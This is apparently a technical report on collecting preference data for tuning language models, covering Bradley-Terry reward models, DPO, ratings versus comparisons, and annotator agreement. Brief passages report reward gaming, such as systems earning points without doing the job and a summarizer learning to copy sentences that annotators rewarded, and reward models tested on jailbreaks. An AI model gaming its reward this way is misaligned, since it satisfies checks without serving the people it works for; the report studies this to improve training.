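# Methods for collecting preference data to tune language models

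## What preference data is and the main ways to produce it

Preference data consists of judgments, made by people or by models standing in for them, about which responses to a prompt are better. Developers use it late in training to steer a language model toward the responses people want. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and has usually also been trained on examples of good responses to instructions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback now often comes from models and some versions involve no reinforcement learning.

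### Why developers ask for judgments

For some requests, a program can check the response by running code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, and training can reward whatever passes. Most requests have no such test. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 56.4% of real use was open-ended, such as stories, advice, brainstorming and explanations. Nobody can write a formula that scores good advice above bad advice.

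*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same difficulty with simulated robots and video games. It is unclear how to compute a score for scrambling an egg from a robot's sensor readings, and a rough score often leads to behavior that earns points without doing the job. Contractors instead watched two clips of the system, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. The researchers used these choices to train a scoring function, then trained the system to earn high scores from it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which most people can recognize but could hardly demonstrate by steering the robot's joints.

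The method depends on results being easier to judge than to produce. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume this is true of many tasks, but note that checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question. Asking for an explanation as well makes judging easier than answering again, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

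Motwani and colleagues tested the assumption on short fiction. Two versions of the Qwen3 model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote several stories per prompt, compared their own stories in pairs and kept the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 judged the kept stories better than single attempts more than half the time, even with only two candidates, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates and the size of the model. This is a weak test, since any judge better than chance would pass it, and GPT-5.2 is itself a model. But after the smaller model was trained on the comparisons, with writing criteria added one after another, human evaluators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

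### The preference pair

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses. The better response is labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". For example, the prompt might be "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?"

Response A reads: "A fridge circulates dry air, and the dry air draws water out of the crumb until it turns hard. Freezing the loaf avoids the problem, and a few minutes in a warm oven will soften bread that has already hardened. So bread goes stale in the fridge because the dry air draws out its water."

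Response B reads: "Starch recrystallizes faster in the cold."

B is correct. *Impact of Storing Condition on Staling and Microbial Spoilage Behavior of Bread* compared loaves stored in plastic bags over ten days. The crumb firmness of white pan bread rose to 424% of its original value in the fridge and 390% at room temperature, although temperature did not affect how much moisture the loaves lost. A is wrong about the cause and repeats itself, but it contains useful advice that B lacks. An annotator who knows about starch will probably pick B, but one who doesn't may well pick A for its detail.

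If the annotator picks B, the pair has B as chosen and A as rejected. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "chosen" means better than the alternative shown, not necessarily correct. Even if both responses had blamed dry air, the annotator could have picked the clearer one, and a model could have learned from that choice.

### Training a reward model

Developers use preference pairs in two ways. The older way begins with a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single score for a response instead of probabilities for the next word. The language model being trained then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

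A preference pair contains a choice and no scores, so training needs a formula that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the hidden score of response $y$. The left side is the probability that a judge chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, and a single score from a reward model has no meaning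 on its own.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the reward model starts out scoring A one point above B, the formula gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Once B leads by one point, the loss is 0.31.

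The formula simplifies how people judge. It implies that people almost never make mistakes when one response is far better, but real annotators sometimes do. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The formula also assumes that everyone judges on the same scale. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that this assumption is not reasonable for a dataset that pools many people's judgments, but mostly adopts it. In the bread example, an annotator who wants advice and one who wants brevity judge on different scales, and the reward model will learn some mixture of the two.

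### Tuning directly with DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to use the same pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the goal of reinforcement learning in RLHF, which is to maximize the score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one.

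Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation around. If scores determine the ideal probabilities, then the probabilities also determine the scores:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term would be very expensive to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between them, so it cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

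$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all pairs in the dataset. The model being trained, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the reference model gives it $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of B by 2 and lowers that of A by 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Training makes larger corrections for pairs that the model still ranks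 wrongly.

The loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses. Lambert describes a common side effect in which both responses become less likely, but the rejected one falls further. Probability then moves to responses that are not in the data.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two uses lead to the same model under idealized conditions, but in the comparisons they review, reinforcement learning with a reward model does better than tuning on a fixed set of pairs. They find most support for the explanation that a rule for scoring responses is simpler than the skill of writing them, and so easier to learn from the data. DPO-style models also often rank responses less accurately than separate reward models do. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that these models can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them,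 contrary to one proposed explanation for the gap. In its experiments, models learned to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once, but could not produce any. Lambert judges that DPO performs only slightly worse than reinforcement learning with a reward model, and reports that developers of leading models still use it extensively because it is simple.

### One prompt, four designs

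Comparison is only one way to produce a preference pair. The table shows what an annotator might do with the two responses about bread under each main design.

| Design | What the annotator does | Resulting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks B | B over A |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Gives A a 2 and B a 4 | B over A |
| Span-level critique | Marks A's first sentence ("wrong cause: starch, not drying") and its last ("repeats the first") | None yet; one for each repair that a reviser makes |
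| Revision | Rewrites A with the right cause and without the repetition | Corrected A over A |

The comparison and the ratings lead to the same pair here, but if the annotator had given both responses a 3, the ratings would have produced no pair. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, notes that people who score responses one at a time find it hard to separate those of similar quality. Ratings do show how large a difference is, which a plain choice does not. A comparison can capture this as well if the annotator also reports preference strength, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Lambert notes that developers often reduce such answers to a plain choice before they train the reward model.

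In the pair "B over A", B is correct, but it is also shorter, has no repetition and offers no advice. The pair doesn't show which of these differences led to the preference, so a reward model could just as well learn from it that short responses are good. Only pairs with a different mix of differences can correct this, such as ones where the preferred response is correct but longer.

Pairing a response with its own revision leaves fewer differences between the two. The corrected version of A might begin, "In the cold, the starch in the crumb turns back into crystals faster, and the crystals make it hard," then continue with the original advice about freezing and reheating. Because both versions contain the advice, a model cannot learn from the pair that advice is bad. However, somebody has to know the right explanation and write it down, which gives up part of the advantage of judging over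 writing. The revision also doesn't show how the corrected version compares with B.

When an annotator has marked the faulty passages, a reviser could divide the comparison even more finely by fixing one fault at a time. Deleting the repetition first would produce a version that is better than A but still wrongly gives dry air as the cause. Correcting the cause would then produce a second version that is better than the first. Each of the two pairs isolates one fault, with the annotator's reason recorded next to it.

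### Three choices behind every design

The four designs differ mainly in the form of the judgment. Every project must also decide who writes the responses and who judges them, and these three choices are largely independent. A judge model can give ratings, for example, and a person can revise a model's response or a model can revise a person's. An experiment that replaces annotators with a judge model and also replaces comparisons with ratings cannot show which change made the difference.

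Preference data can take more forms than the bread example suggests. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) found that annotators usually saw two responses, but some projects showed them four or as many as nine. A full ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. *Bridging the Gap* (2023) describes a standard from the translation industry in which professionals mark each error and record its type and severity.

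The judge may be an annotator, a user of a product, a judge model or sometimes a program. For example, if a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a few lines of code can check which of two poems complies. In a revision, the reviser is both the judge and one of the writers, because the reviser's changes are the judgment.

The responses can come from people, the model being tuned or other models. On-policy data is preference data whose responses come from the model being tuned or a close relative, such as a recent checkpoint (a saved version from earlier in training). *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) gives a typical method, which is to sample two responses to each prompt from the current model and have an automatic ranker choose between them. This makes the pairs relevant to what the model actually writes. If the model never blames dry air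 for stale bread, penalizing that mistake does little to improve it. However, the data becomes outdated as the model changes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that collecting fresh judgments throughout training can raise costs considerably, and describes a compromise in which developers generate one batch from the current model beforehand and mix it with existing data.

Researchers still disagree about how much it matters where the responses come from. *CroCo* (2026) tuned EuroLLM-9B on pairs of responses from another model, aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative, whereas pairs of EuroLLM-9B's own responses had improved it in 10 of 14 settings. Poor data is an unlikely explanation, since aya-3B had improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses, but a larger model may have less to learn from a smaller one's writing.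 Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, reflect a different view. According to Lambert, their developers took every chosen response from a large Qwen model and every rejected one from a very small Qwen model, on the theory that the contrast between the two responses matters more than where they come from. Revisions fall between a model's own responses and outside ones, because the corrected version of A keeps much of the original wording even if a person revises it.

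This report compares the designs on cost, quality, bias and scale. Cost is the time and money needed to produce each useful pair, and the evidence on it comes from timed annotation, prices and statistical theory about how many judgments a reward model needs. Quality is how reliably the pairs identify the better response and how much training on them improves a model, so the evidence includes both agreement between annotators and controlled training experiments. Bias is a systematic tilt toward features such as length that do not make a response better, and auditing finished datasets is the most direct way to find it. Scale is how many pairs a design can supply, and keep supplying as models change. The best evidence on scale is the experience of companies that collect preference data for deployed systems.

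## Statistical theory of what each kind of judgment reveals

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each comparison is a noisy measurement of the gap between two responses' hidden scores. The amount of information it provides depends on the pair. If one response is gibberish, a developer can predict the annotator's choice, so recording it adds almost no information.

### How much one comparison tells

Fisher information measures how precisely observations can pin down an unknown number. Here the unknown is the score gap $d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, and the probability that the annotator picks $y_1$ is $p = \sigma(d)$. Let $c$ be 1 if the annotator picks $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the choice is

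$$\ell(d) = c \log \sigma(d) + (1-c)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

and its slope with respect to $d$ is $c - p$. Fisher information is the variance of this slope. Since $c$ behaves like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the information in one comparison is

$$I(d) = p(1-p)$$

After $n$ comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. With equal responses, 100 comparisons bring it down to 0.2.

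| Score gap | Chance that the higher-scoring response wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed to match 100 at gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 553 |

Judgments on close pairs therefore reveal the most about the size of a gap, but they are a poor way to find out which response is better. At a gap of 3, a single judgment is usually enough to identify the better response. At a gap of 0.2, it takes about 400 judgments for the estimated gap to be two standard errors from zero. Most datasets contain one judgment per pair, so the label on a close pair is nearly random. It becomes useful only when the reward model combines it with labels on similar pairs.

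A reward model can combine them because it describes each response by a list of features $\phi$ and learns a weight for each feature. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the information that one comparison adds about those weights:

$$p(1-p)\,(\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1-\phi_2)^\top$$

The second part is a matrix with large entries where the two responses' features differ. Two responses that differ by one comma will split annotators evenly, but their features are almost identical, so the choice teaches the model almost nothing. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend pairs with varied features and moderate score gaps. They tested eight ways to select pairs for annotation, on two datasets and with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Methods built on this formula performed best overall; the alternatives included selecting the pairs whose predicted outcome was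 closest to even.

Close pairs are still more informative when annotators occasionally answer carelessly. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a comparison of equal responses loses about a fifth of its information, while a comparison of responses with a gap of 3 loses more than half. But the advantage of close pairs can disappear if annotators' errors depend on the pair.

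### When annotators miss the difference

An even split can mean that two responses are equally good, or that one is much better for a reason few annotators notice, such as the correct cause in the bread example. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models both cases by replacing the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula with

$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap that the annotator would perceive after careful study, $\beta$ is how much attention the annotator gives the relevant difference, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. Each choice then provides information $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ about $\Delta$. If the true gap is 5, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is zero, annotators pick the better response only 62% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit estimates the gap as 0.5. Each choice provides less than a hundredth of the information that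 the standard theory predicts for an even pair.

If annotators' attention falls to a tenth, learning which response is better takes about 100 times as many labels. Even unlimited labels would not reveal the size of the true quality gap, because many combinations of quality, attention and default tendency produce the same choices. Selecting different pairs doesn't help if attention to the hidden flaw stays low. The task has to change, for example by giving annotators more time or a reference to check.

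Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, which is better than C. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%, perhaps because C's flaw stands out next to B but not next to A. The majority is correct for every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B above A because B beats C so often.

No set of scores can reproduce these three percentages exactly. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of the choices, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, must add up to zero around any loop of responses. Here they are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2. Xing found loops whose sums differ from zero by more than sampling noise would explain in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. This is evidence against a single scale of scores, but it doesn't necessarily show that voters paid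 little attention, since pooling people with different tastes can produce the same pattern.

### Rankings of several responses

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For four responses with scores $r_1$ to $r_4$, the probability of the order 1, 2, 3, 4 is

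$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_3}}{e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

There are only three factors, because by last place one response is left. The ranking still yields six preference pairs, but they are not independent. If it puts response 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, it must also put 1 above 3. Four responses have only 24 possible orders, whereas six separate comparisons could come out in 64 ways.

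The same Fisher information measures how much a ranking reveals. When the responses are about equally good, picking the best of $m$ carries as much information as $2(1-1/m)$ separate comparisons. A ranking of four is therefore equivalent to 3.8 comparisons, with 1.5 from picking the best of four, 1.33 from the best of the remaining three and 1 from the last two. A ranking of nine is equivalent to 12.3 comparisons, although it yields 36 pairs. Rankings still save reading, since four separate comparisons of different responses would require reading eight responses instead of four. The calculation assumes that annotators take as much care over the last places as over the first.

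Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how quickly a reward model can learn from such data. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model. With $n$ pairwise comparisons, the error in the learned weights is at most on the order of

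$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the error. The constant $\gamma$ has the form $p(1-p)$ at a large score gap, so the guarantee weakens when scores can be far apart.

This bound measures error only in the directions that the data covers. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the highest estimated score leaves an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects. If the developer lowers the estimated scores of responses unlike those in the data, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The penalty in RLHF for drifting away from the reference model has a similar purpose.

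Zhu and colleagues compared two ways to fit scores to rankings. One uses the Plackett-Luce formula directly. The other splits each ranking into pairs and treats them as independent, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions. Both approach the correct scores as data grows, but the direct method needs fewer rankings for the same accuracy once the dataset is large. In simulations with up to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, the direct method had the smaller error, by a wider margin with nine. However, the simulated annotators followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, which favors the direct method.

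### Ratings and personal offsets

A simple model of a rating has three parts:

$$\text{rating} = q_y + b_a + e$$

Suppose annotator $a$ gives response $y$ the rating $q_y + b_a + e$, where $q_y$ is the response's quality, $b_a$ is the annotator's personal offset, and $e$ is random noise. A lenient annotator has a positive offset and a strict one a negative offset. If the same annotator rates two responses, subtracting one rating from the other removes the offset. If a different annotator rates each response, the difference between their offsets remains.

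Suppose one response is better by 1 point, the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the annotators' offsets have a standard deviation of 1. The better response gets the higher rating 92% of the time when one annotator rates both responses, but only 74% of the time when a different annotator rates each. Averaging over many annotators reduces the problem only if developers assign responses to them at random. If one lenient person rates all the responses about cooking, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to responses about cooking.

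The model also shows when ratings are more informative than comparisons. Suppose annotators form the same two noisy impressions in either task, but in a comparison report only which is higher. If the noise is normally distributed, a comparison of nearly equal responses keeps $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the information in the two ratings. When the gap between the responses is twice the standard deviation of the noise in the difference, the comparison keeps only 13%, because its outcome is predictable while the ratings still show how large the gap is. Ratings are therefore more informative if one annotator rates both responses on a fine scale. If different annotators rate them, comparisons of nearly equal responses are more informative once the standard deviation of the annotators' offsets exceeds about three quarters of the standard deviation of the noise in a single impression.

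Both assumptions favor ratings. A five-point scale is coarse, so many responses tie, and people may judge more accurately when they see two responses side by side. Only measuring annotators can show how large the noise and the offsets are. Ratings do show whether both responses are bad, which no number of comparisons can do.

### Mixing ratings and comparisons on a fixed budget

Ratings cost less and comparisons are more precise, so a developer might use both. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, simulated mixing the two with 100 items. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score is the threshold between good and bad. When ratings and comparisons cost the same and they drew items at random, how they split the budget hardly mattered, though using only comparisons did slightly better.

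Mixing ratings and comparisons helped after the simulation's setting was changed. The new setting counted errors on the best items far more heavily, gave a few items very high scores, treated each comparison as three or eight times the effort of a rating, and used the ratings to decide which items to compare. In one version, a measure of accuracy rose from about 0.6 with either type alone to over 0.9 with a mix, and anything from 10% to 90% of the effort on comparisons worked about equally well. But that version allowed effort equal to 100,000 ratings for 100 items, far more than anyone would devote to 100 responses. All simulated annotators also shared one threshold, which removes the personal offsets that make ratings unreliable.

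*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) used a more realistic budget, equal to the effort of four ratings per item. Its algorithm uses earlier judgments to choose each new one and tries to find the best few of 10 to 160 items. The paper assumed that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. In a typical run, the algorithm used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, then shifted to comparisons between items near the cutoff.

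When a comparison cost twice as much as a rating, comparisons alone did about as well as a mix of comparisons and ratings. When a comparison cost three times as much, the loss in quality of the selected items grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mix. Ratings alone were always worse than the mix, with 1.3 to 16 times the loss.

Goldberger and Rudi also tested annotators with different thresholds, half of them strict and half lenient. The loss changed by between −7% and +3%, which suggests that the method tolerates offsets. The test was mild, though, because the offsets were only half as large as the random noise in the ratings. Both studies use simulated judgments and concern selecting the top items from a larger pool. A developer faces a similar task when sampling dozens of responses to a prompt to find the best few. With only two responses per prompt, there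 is no long list to narrow down with ratings.

### What pooled comparisons recover

So far we have assumed that each response has one true quality, but annotators also want different things. Suppose two annotators prefer A to B by 1 unit each and a third prefers B by 5. A wins the vote two to one, but the average favors B by 1 unit, because $(1 + 1 - 5)/3 = -1$. If the third annotator preferred B by only half a unit, the average would favor A, yet the recorded choices would be identical. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

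A Bradley-Terry reward model provably orders responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

The Borda count can pick a different winner than a majority vote. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins only 40% of its comparisons with A but all of its comparisons with C, so it wins 70% overall and scores higher than A. Without C, A would have scored higher. A developer's choice of which responses to include can therefore change which of two others the reward model favors. The earlier reversal under uneven attention works in the same way.

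Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count gives the same order as the average if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This fails when a minority has an unusually large stake in one kind of response. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. A chatbot tuned with a reward model trained on the users' choices would leave the grants out, which would benefit the majority slightly and greatly harm the rest.

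Giving less weight to extreme preferences is not always a flaw, since the people with the most extreme ones may want something dangerous. Annotators can also sometimes gain by lying about their rankings under a Borda count, and the third annotator could claim a preference of 50 units under an average.

Pooling different instructions causes the same problem as pooling different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful response in 4% of cases, compared with 25% for one trained on both halves. They reduced the 25% to 13% by using a model that estimates a range of scores for each response and judging responses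 by the low end of that range. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A developer can avoid some of this mixing by recording which instructions each annotator followed.

### The case for preference strength

Plain choices between responses can fail to show which model is better, even when everyone agrees. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of a single developer choosing between two models. One corrects a dangerous error in medical advice, and the other improves the style of two harmless responses. The second wins on two prompts out of three, but most developers would want the first.

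The proof that choices alone can't always identify the model a developer wants needs only two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 is better on the second. Two developers would make the same choice on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their datasets are therefore identical even though they want different models, so a method that uses only the choices can't give both developers the model they want.

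The Bradley-Terry model infers how strongly people prefer a response from how often they choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would prefer a response without a spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone would prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Frequency measures how easily people recognize the better response, not how much the difference matters.

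The researchers propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five annotators did this for each of more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that it added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per pair. Unlike "slightly better" and "much better", sums of money can be compared as ratios, so a $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements. The researchers prove that training on these sums selects the developer's preferred model if the sums are accurate and cover every prompt and response. This training requires different loss functions from the usual ones.

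The proof assumes that the sums are accurate. In practice, annotators did not pay the sums they named, and hypothetical sums may differ from real ones. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each annotator's sums by their standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This corrects for people who name large sums out of habit, but it also erases the difference between annotators who care deeply about most responses and those who hardly care. The method is therefore better suited to weighing prompts against each other than to weighing people.

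Both impossibility results show that there are preferences for which every method based on plain choices fails, but not that such preferences are common. Whitfill and Slocum tested this with two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred overall. Using only the choices on the three prompts, DPO selected a model that the annotator considered no worse than the other in 83% of 401 cases. A version that used the sums did so in 90%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version that used the sums selected such a model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for the one that used only choices.

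## Measurements of how consistently and how fast people judge

The best format depends on how noisy people's judgments are and how long each one takes. Researchers measure the noise by giving the same pair of responses to several annotators, or to one annotator twice.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two annotators make the same choice. But even people who guess will sometimes agree, and kappa corrects for this:

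$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each answer.

Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs and agree on 73. If each picks the response on the left half the time, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is $(0.73 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.46$. Now suppose they label 100 responses as safe or unsafe, each calls 90 of them safe, and they agree on 85. They would agree on 82 by chance, since $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Kappa is only 0.17, although the annotators agreed more often.

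Kappa can mislead when nearly all answers are the same. Two annotators checked 200 pairs for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how models use remembered preferences. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two annotators, again with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. All these measures depend on how annotators treat ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of responses and reached an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose a response. When both chose a response, kappa averaged 0.68.

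### Two summarization projects at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They hired annotators through the data-labeling company Scale AI and gave them written instructions and about 100 examples. Annotators picked the best of four summaries and had to work quickly, because the model kept training while they judged its latest output. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model had sometimes already learned from that person's choices.

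Annotators preferred the finished model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. However, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are easy to verify. The researchers concluded that annotators had judged something other than the quality they wanted.

OpenAI supervised annotators much more closely in its next project, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions. New annotators then completed paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers sent out comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which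 left time to check the work. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and fired the weakest performers. Annotators also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

The table compares agreement on Reddit summaries. Guessing produces 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two, so the table also gives a kappa, calculated as if people use all the options equally often.

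| Who judged | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two | Kappa, 2019 | Kappa, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| A researcher and an annotator | 38% | 77% | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two annotators | 46% | 72% | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, but annotators' agreement with researchers, corrected for chance, was about three times as high in 2020 as in 2019. Closer supervision is the most likely reason, although the projects also differed in their models and in where they recruited annotators. Agreement among annotators is poor evidence of quality, because they may share a shortcut such as checking for copied sentences. That could explain why annotators in 2019 agreed with each other more than with the researchers on Reddit posts, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

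In 2020, agreement between annotators and researchers also depended on the difficulty of the pairs, ranging from about 65% for the least skilled annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. A similar gain would occur if each person independently picked the better summary 83% of the time. Two people would then agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would agree with a fourth person 78% of the time. The team still usually collected only one judgment per pair, because it wanted more pairs.

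OpenAI found similar agreement on a much wider range of tasks when it built InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test does not explain the high agreement.

### Judging the same pair twice

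Two people who disagree may simply want different things. Repeat tests remove this explanation by asking one person the same question again.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on personal memories. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called a response much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. The scale included "about the same", so some of the other answers may have changed to a tie rather than to the other response.

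The Bradley-Terry model would predict a higher rate for strong preferences, but with so few comparisons a gap of 15 points could be chance. The researchers nevertheless treated slight preferences as unreliable. They trained and tested their reward model on only 291 clear preferences, out of 673 judgments that favored one side.

The same person can also rate the same response differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM, a dataset in which people scored responses on a scale up to 100. One annotator scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. Another response merely repeated the user's prompt, and one annotator scored it 47 one time and 1 another. The paper looks for explanations such as the person having no real opinion, forming one on the spot, or using the scale inconsistently, and it attributes only one case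 to a genuine preference. Because the cases were selected for having different scores, they show how far ratings can move but not how often.

In 2019, OpenAI tried ratings from 1 to 10 before switching to comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues report that good annotators used the scale differently from one another and that scores drifted as the model changed. When most responses deserved a 7 or 8, careless workers could pass quality checks by always giving one of those scores.

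### Ratings and comparisons of the same items

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons of the same responses. They converted each pair of ratings into a choice or a tie. The two formats gave different results for 59% of 500 pairs judged by people.

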